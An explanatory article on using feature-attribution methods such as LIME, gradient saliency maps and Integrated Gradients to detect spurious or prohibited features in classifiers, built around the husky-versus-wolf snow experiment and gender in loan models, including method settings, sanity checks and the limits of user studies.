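# Detecting Spurious Correlations with Feature Attribution: Snow in a Wolf Classifier and Gender in Loan Models

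## Spurious features, prohibited features and feature attribution

Feature attribution methods explain a machine-learning model's prediction for a particular input by scoring how much each part of the input (a patch of a photograph, a word in a message, a line on a loan application) contributed to that prediction. Researchers and auditors use the scores to catch models that rely on features they shouldn't. For example, a wolf detector might rely on snow in the background, which is a spurious feature, and a loan model might rely on the applicant's gender, which is a prohibited one.

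Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, trained a program to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. They picked the training pictures so that every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did. The program then labelled a picture "wolf" if it had snow or a light background at the bottom, and "husky" otherwise, regardless of the animal's colour, position or pose. It therefore labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf. The researchers built in this flaw to test whether attributions would help people spot it. They produced the attributions with LIME, a method they introduced in the same paper. LIME explains a single prediction by fitting a simple linear model to the program's outputs on altered copies of the input.

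Kaufman, Endres, Brun and colleagues (2025), in *Your Model Is Unfair, Are You Even Aware?*, built a loan model in which gender has the same role as snow in the wolf classifier. They took each person's age, education, occupation, weekly working hours and sex from census records, and turned a prediction of income into a recommendation to grant or refuse a loan. In these data, 31% of men and 11% of women get the loan, and a model trained on them without any fairness constraint recommends loans to men more often. The team then searched the records for two people who differed only in sex but got opposite recommendations from the model, and found such a pair. The pair shows that sex alone can change the model's recommendation, but it doesn't show how often this happens, because the team chose it for that difference.

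Both programs are classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input, described by its features, and returns one of a fixed set of labels, usually with a probability attached. Nobody writes the rule by hand. Developers collect training data, which are examples with the right label attached, and an algorithm adjusts the numbers inside the function until it makes few errors on them. In the notation of *UNMASK* (2026), a study of shortcuts in text classifiers, training picks the parameters θ that minimise

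(1/N) Σ ℓ(f_θ(x_i), y_i)

where x_i is one of the N examples, y_i is its label, f_θ(x_i) is the classifier's output and ℓ is the penalty for a wrong answer. The sum has no term for how the classifier arrives at its output. Any feature that lowers the penalty will do, whether that is a muzzle or a snowdrift. And the snowdrift often wins. Steinmann and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders*, a survey of the field, explain that models tend to pick up the unintended feature when it is easier to learn than the intended one, or less noisy in the data at hand. A white background is about as easy as features get.

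A developer could read the rule directly from a small enough model and see the problem. But many of the most accurate models are black boxes, with so many interacting parts that even specialists cannot tell by inspection what drives the output. (An investigator also "treats a model as a black box" by feeding in inputs and recording outputs without looking inside.) Feature attribution is usually a post hoc explanation, produced after the model is trained and without changing it.

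### Why held-out accuracy misses a shortcut

Developers usually test a classifier by measuring its accuracy on held-out data, which is labelled data they set aside before training. This test catches a model that has only memorised its training examples, but not one that relies on a quirk of the whole dataset, because the held-out data has the same quirk.

Ribeiro and colleagues cite a medical dataset in which the patient's ID number correlated heavily with the label. An ID number has no medical content, but the way data is collected can easily link it to the label, for instance if a specialist clinic and a general one each number patients in their own range and then pool their files. A classifier with access to the ID would do well in training and equally well on held-out patients, whose numbers come from the same ranges, but it could fail badly at a hospital with a different numbering scheme.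 The problem would be hard to notice from the predictions alone, since most of them would be right, but a feature attribution would list the patient ID among the reasons for them.

Suppose a classifier uses only a spurious feature, which agrees with the true label in a share *p* of the collected examples and a share *q* of later cases. Its accuracy is about *p* on held-out data and *q* in use. If *p* is 0.95 and *q* is 0.5, developers measure about 95% accuracy for a classifier that is right only half the time in use. A larger held-out set gives a more precise estimate of *p* but no information about *q*.

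Ribeiro and colleagues also measured such a gap. They trained a classifier on 20 newsgroups, a collection of internet discussion posts, to separate messages about Christianity from messages about atheism. Its accuracy was 94.0% on held-out messages but 57.3% on web pages about the same two subjects. The attributions pointed to words like "Posting", a part of the message header with no bearing on religion. That word appeared in 22% of the training messages, and 99% of those were in the atheism group. *LIME* (2016), a blog post on the method, reports a similar pattern in the held-out messages, where "Posting" appeared in almost 20% of messages but only twice under Christianity.

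The researchers then trained a second version after deleting many of the misleading features by hand. It scored lower on the held-out messages (88.6%) but higher on the web pages (69.0%), so choosing by held-out accuracy would have meant picking the worse version. Headers probably do not account for the whole drop. The cleaned classifier still scored almost 20 points lower on the web pages than on the held-out messages. The web pages are a different kind of text, and the cleaning may have missed some words.

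Outside data exposed the problem here, but only because someone had collected 819 web pages for each subject. According to *ShortcutProbe* (2025), it is hard without such data to tell a robust model from one that is "right for the wrong reasons".

### One prediction and the whole model

An attribution score has a sign and a size. In one illustration from Ribeiro and colleagues, a model predicts that a patient has flu; sneezing and headache get positive scores, and the absence of fatigue gets a negative one. The *LIME* post describes another classifier for the newsgroup messages, which gave one message a probability of 0.57 of being about atheism. The words "Host" and "NNTP", again from the header, accounted for 0.14 and 0.12 of that probability. If the scores are right, deleting both words should lower it to 0.57 − 0.14 − 0.12 = 0.31, and the actual result was close to this.

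A model relies on a feature if changing that feature alone changes its output. Deleting words from the input tests this directly, so it is better evidence than attribution scores, which estimate it indirectly. Researchers call an explanation faithful to the degree that it correctly describes how the model behaves, and some explanations are not very faithful.

Even a perfectly faithful attribution explains only one prediction. Ribeiro and colleagues distinguish between deciding whether to act on a prediction and deciding whether to deploy a model. LIME's linear fit informs the first decision, because it approximates the model only near the input being explained. A feature that matters there may be unimportant to the model as a whole, and vice versa.

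An explanation of one prediction can mislead about how a model behaves overall. *EXSUM* (Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah, 2022) shows this with a model that classifies sentences as positive or negative. The paper uses SHAP, a family of methods that estimates Shapley values (a feature's Shapley value is its average marginal contribution to the prediction over all the orders in which one could add the features). In one sentence, the word "memorable" scored 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. Across the test sentences, only 3.1% of the words more positive than "memorable" scored at least as high, though one would naturally expect them all to. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1 to cover 90% of these words, and from a range that wide we learn little more than that positive words rarely count against a positive classification.

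Zhou and colleagues apply the same caution to lending. A large attribution score for gender for one applicant is a reason to suspect the model, and a small one is mildly reassuring, but showing whether the model discriminates requires evidence from a population of applicants.

### Irrelevant features and prohibited features

Steinmann and colleagues call a correlation between a feature and the label spurious if the feature is not relevant to solving the task in the intended way. Relevance depends on the task and cannot be determined from the data. Snow is irrelevant if the task is to name the animal in a photograph, but it would be the right feature to use if the task were to sort photographs by habitat. *UNMASK* offers a purely statistical test, under which an attribute *a* has a spurious correlation with a label *y* if P(Y = y | A = a) differs from P(Y = y). Taken alone, this test is too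 broad, because the shape of a wolf's muzzle passes it as easily as snow does. A person still has to judge whether a correlation has a meaningful connection to the task.

Some of these links exist in the world, while others come from how the data was collected. Waterbirds spend more time near water than landbirds do, so even a representative sample will show that pattern. But if one photographer's signature happens to appear only on the waterbird pictures, the link comes from the collection. The link between snow and wolves in the wolf experiment also came from the collection, since the researchers hand-picked wolf pictures with snow.

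A spurious correlation is a property of the data, while a shortcut is a spurious feature that the trained model relies on. *UNMASK* distinguishes between them, which matters because a model may exploit only some of the spurious correlations in its training data. If every wolf photo in the training set has snow in the background, that is a reason to check whether the classifier relies on snow, but it doesn't show that it does.

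A classifier that uses snow to identify wolves also fails when the background changes. A loan model that uses gender may not have this weakness. Suppose men and women in some population repay at different rates, and the difference holds across years and cities. Gender then predicts repayment, and using it makes the model more accurate. New test data won't reveal an error, because using gender is not a mistake in the statistical sense.

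In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act is implemented through Regulation B, a set of rules issued by the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB). Under the CFPB's *§ 1002.6 Rules concerning evaluation of applications*, a creditor may not consider sex in any aspect of a credit transaction, even when it is informative. A statistically sound scoring system may, however, use age as a predictive variable, as long as it does not count an elderly applicant's age against them. The section also forbids lenders to use aggregate statistics on how likely any category of people is to have children, even if the statistics are accurate.

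Zhou and colleagues make the same separation when they write that a loan model's gender score should be low "for reasons of fairness". Steinmann and colleagues treat credit scoring by race or gender as a form of bias. They think the reasons for rejecting it may differ from the reasons for rejecting snow, but that the technical differences are small. That seems right about the computation, since an attribution method handles a gender column and a patch of snow with the same arithmetic. The evidence of a fault is different, though. A developer who suspects that a classifier relies on snow can test it on huskies in snow and wolves on grass and see whether accuracy falls. A loan model that relies on gender may stay accurate on new applicants, and may even become less accurate when the lender removes the gender column, so a developer who looks only for lost accuracy could miss the fault.

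A gender link can also be spurious. The sample might over-represent women who defaulted, or the labels might record what past loan officers decided instead of who repaid. The census model's data contain incomes but no repayments, so they cannot be used to determine whether sex predicts repayment. A high gender score is compatible with any of these situations, and telling them apart requires information about where the data came from.

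### Protected attributes, proxies and two kinds of discrimination

The law forbids basing certain decisions on protected attributes, such as gender, race and religion. A proxy is a permitted feature that carries information about a protected attribute, as a job title can about gender. Deleting the gender column leaves its proxies in the data. In *Structural Gender Bias in Credit Scoring*, Navya, Sreekanth and Uma Sankari (2026) partly recovered gender from the remaining columns of 30,000 Taiwanese credit records, with a score of up to 0.65 on a scale where guessing gets 0.5 and perfect separation gets 1.

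Lawyers distinguish two kinds of discrimination. Disparate treatment means treating a person differently because of a protected attribute. The matched pair in the census model is an example, since the two applicants' inputs to the model differ only in sex. Disparate impact means that a rule produces worse outcomes for a protected group without mentioning that group. For example, a lender that requires ten years of unbroken employment treats a man and a woman with the same work history identically, but it turns away more women if more women than men have taken time out to raise children.

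Feature attribution can help assess disparate treatment, which depends on what the model does with a feature. Disparate impact can be measured by counting who gets loans, without explaining the model.

The legality of disparate impact in US lending is currently in dispute. The CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002* records a final rule of April 2026 stating that the Act does not recognise liability for disparate impact. Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*, announced a lawsuit against the change in October 2026. Under the amended text, a proxy still counts as discrimination if somebody designed or applied it intending to favour or disfavour a protected group.

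An audit for snow and an audit for gender can follow the same steps. The auditor first computes attributions for individual predictions and interprets them with care, because a score depends on the method and on what the method compares the input with. The auditor then searches many explanations for a pattern, since nobody can read an explanation for every prediction and the feature at fault may be one that no one has thought of. A pattern is only a suspicion until the auditor confirms it by changing the input, often with a paired test, which runs the model on two inputs that differ only in the suspect feature and compares the outputs. Finally, someone has to judge whether the feature is irrelevant, prohibited, both or neither, and what the finding justifies doing about the model or about one applicant's refusal.

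## How to compute an attribution for one image

LIME makes altered copies of a photograph by hiding parts of it. It then fits a linear model to the classifier's outputs on those copies and uses the model's weights as the attribution scores.

### LIME step by step

For an image, the procedure that Ribeiro and colleagues describe comes to six steps.

1. Cut the image into superpixels, which are patches of adjacent, similar pixels. Each superpixel counts as one feature.
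2. Make many copies of the image and grey out a random subset of the superpixels in each.
3. Run the classifier on every copy and record the probability of the label in question.
4. Weight each copy by how close it is to the original.
5. Select K superpixels with Lasso, a kind of linear regression that penalises large weights and so sets many of them to exactly zero.
6. Fit a linear model to the recorded probabilities by weighted least squares, using only those K superpixels.

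Write x for the original image, z for an altered copy, and f(z) for the classifier's probability on that copy. Write z′ for the list of ones and zeros that records which superpixels are visible (1) and which are grey (0). The linear model is g(z′) = w · z′, which adds up the weights w of the visible superpixels. LIME's explanation of the prediction for x is

ξ(x) = argmin_{g ∈ G} L(f, g, π_x) + Ω(g)

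Here G is the set of linear models LIME may choose from, and "argmin" means the member g that makes the expression after it as small as possible. Ω(g) is a penalty for complexity. For images it is zero if g uses at most K superpixels and infinite otherwise, so it acts as a hard cap. L is the weighted squared loss, a sum over all the copies:

L(f, g, π_x) = Σ π_x(z) (f(z) − g(z′))²

The weight of each copy comes from an exponential kernel:

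π_x(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²)

D(x, z) is the distance between the copy and the original, and σ is the kernel width. A copy has weight 1 at distance zero, 0.37 at distance σ, and 0.02 at distance 2σ. The weighting favors nearby copies because a classifier with a complicated overall rule may still behave almost linearly around one image.

LIME uses Lasso to choose K superpixels because an exact search for the best K is infeasible. There are over 75 billion ways to pick 10 superpixels out of 60. LIME relaxes the Lasso penalty until K superpixels have non-zero weights, then discards those weights and refits on the chosen superpixels without the penalty.

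LIME software differs from the LIME paper and from one version to another, so "we used LIME" doesn't specify a single computation. *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* (Garreau and Mardaoui, 2021) analyses the default code, which makes 1,000 copies of the image, hides each superpixel with probability one half, and fills hidden superpixels with their own average colour instead of grey. The code then fits all the superpixels at once using ridge regression, which shrinks the weights a little without removing any, and includes a constant term (the intercept). Users usually look at the five superpixels with the largest positive weights. The R version documented by tidymodels uses 50 superpixels and a grey fill, while deel-ai's Xplique library makes only 150 copies by default.

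### An invented example with two superpixels

Suppose a photograph has only two superpixels, snow and animal, which gives four possible copies. The table lists invented wolf probabilities for two models, and the last column shows the best linear fit to the second model with all four copies weighted equally.

| Visible | First model | Second model | Linear fit to second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Snow and animal | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.70 |
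| Snow alone | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Animal alone | 0.15 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Neither | 0.10 | 0.10 | −0.10 |

In the first model, showing the snow adds 0.75 to the output whether or not the animal is visible, and showing the animal adds 0.05 whether or not the snow is visible. A linear model with an intercept of 0.10 and scores of 0.75 for snow and 0.05 for animal matches all four outputs exactly. These scores correctly show that the first model relies almost entirely on snow.

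The second model outputs 0.90 when both superpixels are visible and 0.10 otherwise. The fit gives each superpixel a score of 0.40, with an intercept of −0.10, and is off by 0.20 on all four outputs. Someone who saw only the scores would expect snow alone to raise the probability from 0.10 to 0.50, but it stays at 0.10. A third model with outputs of 0.90, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.10 would get the same two scores with no error. A reader therefore needs the size of the error as well as the scores to tell a model that adds up two clues from one that needs both together.

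Weighting also changes the scores. If the kernel is so narrow that the copy with neither superpixel has almost no weight, the linear fit to the second model passes through the other three copies, and each score doubles to 0.80. This is a fair description of the second model near the original, where hiding either superpixel lowers the probability by 0.80. But the linear model predicts a probability of −0.70 for the blank copy, and its weighted error is still almost zero because that copy has so little weight.

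Garreau and Mardaoui derived the general pattern for a detector that outputs 1 when every pixel of some shape is lit up and 0 otherwise. If the whole shape lies inside one superpixel, that superpixel scores 1. If the shape is spread over p superpixels and the kernel is wide, each scores about 1/2^(p−1), which is 1/2 for two superpixels and 1/8 for four, regardless of how much of the shape it contains. A cue can therefore look weak merely because the segmentation split it across several superpixels.

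Investigators often report the quality of the fit as R², the share of the variation in the classifier's outputs that the linear model reproduces. *Non-identifiability of Explanations from Model Behavior in Deep Networks* (2026) states that if the approximation is poor, the coefficients "cannot be treated as explanations". By that standard, many published LIME images should have R² printed next to them.

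### What the settings can spoil

How consistently LIME ranks regions from run to run depends heavily on the choice of superpixels. In *When Superpixels Fail on Documents*, Telnoff, Boros and colleagues (2026) ran LIME repeatedly on a classifier of scanned documents, changing only the random copies between runs. They measured how well the rankings of the regions agreed, with 1 for identical rankings. Quickshift, the default segmentation algorithm, scored 0.432, and SLIC, another algorithm that groups pixels by colour and position, scored 0.792. Agreement rose to 0.933 when they used the boxes around pieces of text as regions, and to 0.975 with a plain grid of 16 cells. Much of the difference comes from the number of regions, since fewer regions mean fewer weights to estimate from the same number of copies. When they combined the text boxes with finer and finer grids, agreement fell from 0.843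 to 0.615. The best linear fit had an R² of only 0.571.

Segmentation can also hide a shortcut. Many documents in this dataset carry ID codes specific to their category, and other researchers had found that covering the codes lowers classifiers' accuracy. Telnoff and colleagues examined 60 documents. With text boxes as segments, LIME ranked the ID code first in 15 of them. With SLIC, the code made the top five in only 5 of those 15, and in the other 10 its average rank was about 39, too low for a reader checking the top segments to see it. A SLIC superpixel tends to merge the small code with the paper around it, which dilutes its score. The sample is small, and the comparison favours text boxes because it covers only documents where they had ranked the code first.

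Then there is the fill. For a model that multiplies each pixel value x_u by a coefficient λ_u and adds up the results, Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the score of a superpixel J settles at

Σ_{u ∈ J} λ_u (x_u − x̄_u)

where x̄_u is the value that replaces pixel u when LIME hides it. Now take a patch of even, white snow. The default fill replaces it with its own average colour, which is white. Every difference x_u − x̄_u is close to zero, and so is the score, however large the coefficients are. A classifier that responds to a light background would still get its light background in every copy. Real snow has some texture and real classifiers are not linear, so the blindness will rarely be total, but an auditor who suspects snow should not use this default. A grey fill solves the problem for snow and creates the same one for anything grey.

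In *Inpainting Insights*, Lindl, Chaves and Garreau (2026) tried eight ways of filling hidden patches in a photograph that a classifier had labelled "band-aid", including black, the average colour of the image and the average colour of the neighbouring superpixels. None ranked the band-aid first. The team suggests two causes for such failures: the fill may resemble what it covers, or the outline of the patch may reveal the object. When they used inpainting instead, in which a second neural network paints in plausible content, the band-aid ranked first. But when slivers of three rose hips stuck out around the edge of a hidden patch, the network painted the rose hips back in, and the team had to enlarge the patches by a few pixels to get rid of them.

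The evidence that the band-aid mattered to the classifier is the classifier's gradient at that spot, plus common sense. On 100 other photographs, Lindl and colleagues cropped each image to its high-scoring superpixels and measured how confidently the classifier recognised the crop. Inpainting modestly improved the average on this measure, from −1.63 to −1.82 (lower is better), but an explanation took about 12 seconds instead of 4.

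They also ran each method ten times per photograph and compared the rankings of the ten strongest superpixels. Agreement was highest for ordinary LIME (0.889), followed by their method (0.852) and an older inpainting version (0.723). These figures are not comparable with those for documents, which cover every region, including the many unimportant ones whose order is mostly noise. Despite its high agreement, ordinary LIME had missed the band-aid, as had the older inpainting version. An unstable ranking is useless, so stability is worth checking, but stability doesn't show that a ranking is correct.

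The kernel width is supposed to keep LIME close to the original image, but it hardly does so with the default settings. The code measures distance by the share of superpixels hidden. A copy with a tenth of them hidden has weight 0.98, compared with 0.50 when half are hidden and 0.02 when nine-tenths are. But LIME hides each superpixel with probability one half, so almost every copy has about half of them hidden. With 60 superpixels, around three-quarters of the copies have between 26 and 34 hidden, and their weights lie between 0.39 and 0.61. The scores therefore describe how the classifier behaves on half-hidden photographs. The paper's version randomly chooses how many superpixels are visible as well as which ones, which gives a wider range of copies.

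A kernel can also be too narrow. According to the deel-ai documentation, users who don't adjust the width to the size of their inputs will get similarities close to zero for every copy. The squared loss then almost vanishes. *GLIME* (2023) gives a version of the objective for images that includes the ridge penalty. In that version, the penalty would outweigh the loss and pull every score towards zero.

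More copies make the scores steadier but require more queries to the classifier. Garreau and Mardaoui proved that the scores converge as the number of copies grows. However, the number that guarantees a given precision rises with the seventh power of the number of superpixels and with a factor of exp(4/ν²), where ν is the kernel width in the code. At the default width of 0.25, that factor is about 6 × 10²⁷. Far fewer copies are enough in practice, so the bound is too loose to help choose a number. Repeating the run to see whether the ranking holds is more informative.

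K limits how many superpixels an explanation shows. Ribeiro and colleagues used K = 10 to explain predictions of Inception, an image classifier from Google. If snow covers 20 superpixels, 10 can't show all of it, and if each snow superpixel has a small score, the animal's head may rank above all of them. Sampling noise can then determine which snow superpixels appear at all. A larger K avoids this but gives the reader a more cluttered picture.

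Changing LIME's settings doesn't help if superpixels can't represent the feature the model uses. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tone covers the whole image, so although LIME still returns a score for every superpixel, hiding superpixels doesn't test how the model would label the same photograph in ordinary colours.

### Attributions from gradients

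Someone who has access to the inside of a neural network can use its derivatives instead of altered copies. Let S(x) be the network's score for one label. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, define the main methods (a saliency map is an attribution drawn as an image, usually with one score per pixel). The simplest is the input gradient:

E_grad(x) = ∂S/∂x

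It gives, for each pixel, the rate at which the score would change if the pixel's value changed slightly. Gradient maps tend to look like noise, so SmoothGrad averages them over N copies of the image with random noise g_i added:

E_SG(x) = (1/N) Σ E_grad(x + g_i)

Gradients also have a problem with saturation. Suppose a network has a single input and S(x) = min(x, 1). At x = 2 the gradient is zero, because a small change makes no difference, even though the input is the only reason the score is 1 and not 0. Integrated Gradients deals with this by averaging the gradient along a straight path from a baseline x̄, often a black image, to the actual input:

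E_IG(x) = (x − x̄) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x̄ + α(x − x̄))/∂x dα

The variable α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the input. In the example, with a baseline of 0, the gradient is 1 along the first half of the path and 0 along the second. The average gradient is 0.5, and multiplying it by x − x̄ = 2 gives 1, the full difference between S(2) and S(0). The baseline has the same weakness as LIME's fill, since a pixel that equals its baseline value always scores zero.

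Garreau and Mardaoui showed that for smooth models, LIME's scores are close to the Integrated Gradients summed over each superpixel, with the filled-in image as the baseline. They measured the overlap between the two methods' top five superpixels as the number in both lists divided by the number in at least one. The overlap was 0.99 for a very small network and 0.35 for a version of Inception, where chance would give about 0.05.

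Guided Backprop changes how the gradient is computed. Ordinary backpropagation computes gradients from the network's output back to its input, passing through units called ReLUs, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. Guided Backprop sets every negative gradient value to zero as it passes back through a ReLU. The resulting pictures are crisp and attractive, but they no longer show the derivative of anything the network computes. Another method, Grad-CAM, uses gradients at the network's last convolutional layer to draw a coarse heat map, and Guided Grad-CAM multiplies that map by the one from Guided Backprop.

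### Maps that survive the loss of the model

Adebayo and colleagues noticed that some saliency maps look much like the output of an edge detector, a filter that traces outlines without using a classifier. To test whether the maps depended on the classifier, they replaced the trained weights of an Inception network with random numbers, starting at the output and working back through 17 blocks, and recomputed the maps at each stage. They did the same with smaller networks trained on pictures of digits and clothes.

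When the network's weights were randomized, erasing everything it had learned, the gradient and Grad-CAM maps changed, but the Guided Backprop and Guided Grad-CAM maps barely did. This would be a serious problem for someone checking a wolf classifier, because a network with random weights would produce much the same crisp outline of the wolf as a trained one. They could mistake that outline for proof that the network relies on the animal.

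In the Integrated Gradients map, the bird in one test photograph stayed visible after several blocks were randomised, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar. But the signs of the scores were scrambled almost at once, and the correlation between the signed maps fell to about zero. The method multiplies the gradient by x − x̄, so the image appears in the map whatever the gradient is.

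In a second test, the team trained networks on shuffled labels until the networks had memorised over 95% of the labels. Such a network has learned nothing about what distinguishes a 0 from other digits. The Guided Backprop maps changed somewhat but still highlighted most of the digit.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argued that the choice of images had biased the test. A picture of a digit contains only the digit, so a correct map for the trained network and a map for a random one would both highlight it. They built tasks in which the two maps should differ. In one, they placed two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and only one of them determined the label. The Guided Backprop map for the trained network highlighted the espresso, while the maps for networks without that training highlighted both halves. This shows that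 Guided Backprop can depend on the model, but the evidence is mostly a few example maps judged by eye, and the original result still applies to ordinary photographs.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) pointed out in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* that a map of pure random noise gets a top score on the randomisation test, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Gradient maps are noisy, which may explain part of their good results. In a second test, the researchers left the trained network unchanged, blurred the highest-scoring regions of 1,000 photographs and measured how far the prediction fell. Guided Backprop clearly beat the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients on this test. They also noted that randomising the top of a network leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to a patch of lake, the random layers above can't respond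 to it either, so a faithful map should stay partly the same.

Binder and colleagues accept that a map should change when the model does, but they recommend using the test only as a yes-or-no check, not to rank methods by how much their maps change. That seems right. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) also urges caution, because a method can pass and still be useless for the task at hand. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) cites the objections but still runs the test as one of several diagnostics. Results may also depend on the type of network. *Does Explainability Transfer?* (2026) compared 13 attribution methods on eight networks and found that rankings from convolutional networks, the older standard for images, do not reliably carry over to vision transformers.

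Two recent reruns show that the result of the randomisation test depends heavily on where the randomisation stops. In *FedXCrop* (2026), a study of crop disease, SmoothGrad maps still had a correlation of 0.75 with the originals after the final layer was randomised, and 0.81 after the next block was. *FedXCrop* counts this as a partial failure. The correlation fell to 0.32 or lower once the randomisation reached earlier blocks, roughly as one would expect if the lower layers had been keeping the maps similar to the originals. *Playing the network backward* (2026) randomised the convolutional and linear layers all the way down in three networks, and SmoothGrad's correlations were between 0.01 and 0.23.

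The second rerun included LIME. On two of the three networks, the pixel rankings before and after randomisation correlated at only about 0.25, but the edges in the two maps matched closely, at about 0.86. The third network's output stopped depending on the superpixels, so LIME returned a blank map. The edges match because they come from the segmentation, which LIME computes from the photograph before it queries the classifier. When a LIME picture shows a neat outline around a wolf, the segmentation algorithm drew it, and only the choice of which patches to highlight carries information about the model.

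## The husky and wolf experiment: design, results and limits

Ribeiro and colleagues deliberately trained a wolf classifier to rely on snow, then showed students its predictions to test whether LIME's explanations would help people notice this reliance and stop trusting the classifier.

### What the students saw

The classifier had two parts. The first was Inception, which had already learned from other photographs. The researchers ran each picture through it but took their features from its first max-pooling layer, near the input. (Max-pooling shrinks a grid of numbers by keeping the largest value in each small neighbourhood.) Layers this early mostly respond to simple things such as edges and patches of colour. The second part was a logistic regression, which weights the features, adds them up and turns the total into a probability:

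P(wolf | x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(b + w · φ(x))))

Here φ(x) is the list of features for photograph x, and training adjusts the numbers w and b. Only this second part was trained to tell wolves from huskies, using 20 pictures. With so few examples and thousands of features, many choices of w separate the two groups perfectly, and nothing in the training data favoured those that relied on the animal over those that relied on the snow. On 60 further pictures, the classifier predicted "wolf" when there was snow and "husky" when there was not.

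The subjects were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one graduate course in machine learning, because the task required some familiarity with spurious correlations. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's labels but no explanations. The classifier had correctly labeled four wolves on snow and four huskies without snow. It had mislabeled one wolf without snow as a husky and one husky on snow as a wolf.

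The researchers asked the students whether they trusted the algorithm to work well in the real world, why, and how they thought it distinguished the animals. They then showed the students the same ten photographs with LIME's explanations and repeated the questions. Three evaluators read the answers independently and decided by majority whether each student had named snow, or the background, as something the classifier might be using.

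| Out of 27 students | Before explanations | After explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Trusted the classifier | 10 | 3 |
| Named snow or the background | 12 | 25 |

### A planted flaw, retold as a discovery

The original paper states that the classifier was deliberately flawed: "We trained this bad classifier intentionally". But the experiment is often retold as an accident, in which somebody trained a wolf detector, thought it worked, and learned from LIME that it was detecting snow. That version started close to the source, with *Husky or wolf?* (2017), a University of California, Irvine report on a talk by Singh. It describes a classifier that one of Singh's students made in a few hours and that "seemed to work—at first". Similarly, the user study instructions in *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) explain that most of the wolf pictures "happened to include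 snowy scenes".

Another common mistake is to attribute the flaw to the wrong model. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) write in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* that the 2016 team used LIME to show "an Inception-V3 model's reliance on the snow background". The reliance on snow came from a logistic regression trained on low-level features that Inception supplied, but a reader would take the quotation to mean that Inception itself used snow to recognise wolves. The version number is also doubtful, because the 2016 paper gives none and cites the publication that introduced the first Inception.

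Both slips make the evidence look stronger than it is. The experiment's designers planted the flaw in a tiny model and made it as visible as they could, so the result is weaker evidence that LIME can find unsuspected flaws than if it had found one in a widely used network. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues cite the experiment as one of the demonstrations that made explanations look effective for finding shortcuts. Their own blinded study of 200 people did not support that view.

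### Other reasons the answers could have changed

Chance is not a plausible explanation for the rise from 12 to 25. The paper gives only the totals, so we don't know how many students switched in each direction. But if the explanations had no effect, and students who changed their answer were equally likely to change it either way, the probability of a net shift of 13 or more would be at most 0.0024, whatever the pattern of switching. Chance is harder to rule out for the fall in trust. The corresponding probability is 0.016 if seven students lost trust and none gained it, but 0.09 if all ten who had trusted the classifier lost trust and three others gained it.

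All 27 students answered twice, and no comparison group answered twice without seeing explanations, so the explanations may not account for all of the increase in students who noticed the snow. The second time, the students had already thought about the problem and were looking at the same ten photographs again, and the repeated question may have hinted that their first answer was incomplete. Some of the 15 who missed the snow at first would probably have found it on a second look without the explanations, but we can't tell how many.

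The photographs also made the snow fairly easy to find. Snow matched the classifier's label in all ten, while the animal matched it in only eight, and the two mistakes were the only pictures where the animal was not on its usual background. A student could work out the rule without LIME by comparing the mistakes, and 12 students at least mentioned it. But all the students had also speculated about other patterns, and Ribeiro and colleagues report that they were much more certain about the snow after seeing LIME's explanations. So LIME may have helped some students choose between guesses they already had, which is useful but easier than suggesting a cause that no one has thought of.

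The students saw only a bad classifier, so the experiment can't show whether explanations help people tell a good classifier from a bad one. Perhaps the students would have trusted any classifier less after seeing a picture cut up into patches.

In *The Effects of Meaningful and Meaningless Explanations on Trust*, Nourani, Kabir and colleagues (2019) showed 60 students the output of a simulated classifier of cats and dogs, which was right 95% of the time for some participants and 70% for others. One group saw no explanations. A second saw highlights on telling features such as ears and snouts, and a third saw highlights mostly on the background or on nondescript patches of fur. The researchers drew all the highlights by hand. After 40 examples, the participants predicted whether the classifier would get each of 50 new pictures right.

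Participants who had seen background highlights expected significantly more mistakes than those in the other two groups, although the classifier's observed accuracy had been the same. Sensible highlights made no clear difference compared with none, which is evidence against the idea that explanations lower trust in general. Because these highlights did not describe any model, the result also suggests that people lose trust when a highlight looks wrong to them, whether or not it is accurate. If LIME had wrongly highlighted snow for a sound wolf classifier, the students might also have lost trust in that classifier.

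### The newsgroup studies

The same 2016 paper contains two studies with a better outcome measure. They use the original classifier of messages about Christianity and atheism and the cleaned version, which scored lower on held-out messages but higher on web pages. The researchers could check people's judgements against the web page results, but they had no such check for the students' trust in the wolf classifier.

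In the first study, workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, chose which of the two classifiers would do better in the real world. They knew the basics about religion but were not experts in machine learning. Each worker saw explanations from both classifiers side by side for six messages, with up to six words highlighted in each. The researchers randomised which classifier appeared on which side, and ran each version of the study with 100 workers. They compared LIME with a simpler method that removes the most influential words one at a time. They also compared randomly selected messages with messages chosen so that their explanations covered many important words.

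Most workers picked the better classifier in every version, and they did best with LIME and the chosen messages. The study again has no group without explanations, but that matters less here because random guessing gives a baseline of 50%. The comparison was still easy, since workers mainly had to notice that "Posting" has nothing to do with God.

In the second study, workers tried to repair the worse classifier. Ten people each looked at ten-word explanations of ten messages and marked the words that the classifier should not use. The researchers deleted those words and retrained, which gave ten new classifiers. Five new workers then cleaned each of these separately, which gave 50 classifiers, and a third round with five more workers for each gave 250. A round took 3.6 minutes on average. The workers never saw the web pages or knew that they existed, yet accuracy on those pages rose as the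 cleaning went on.

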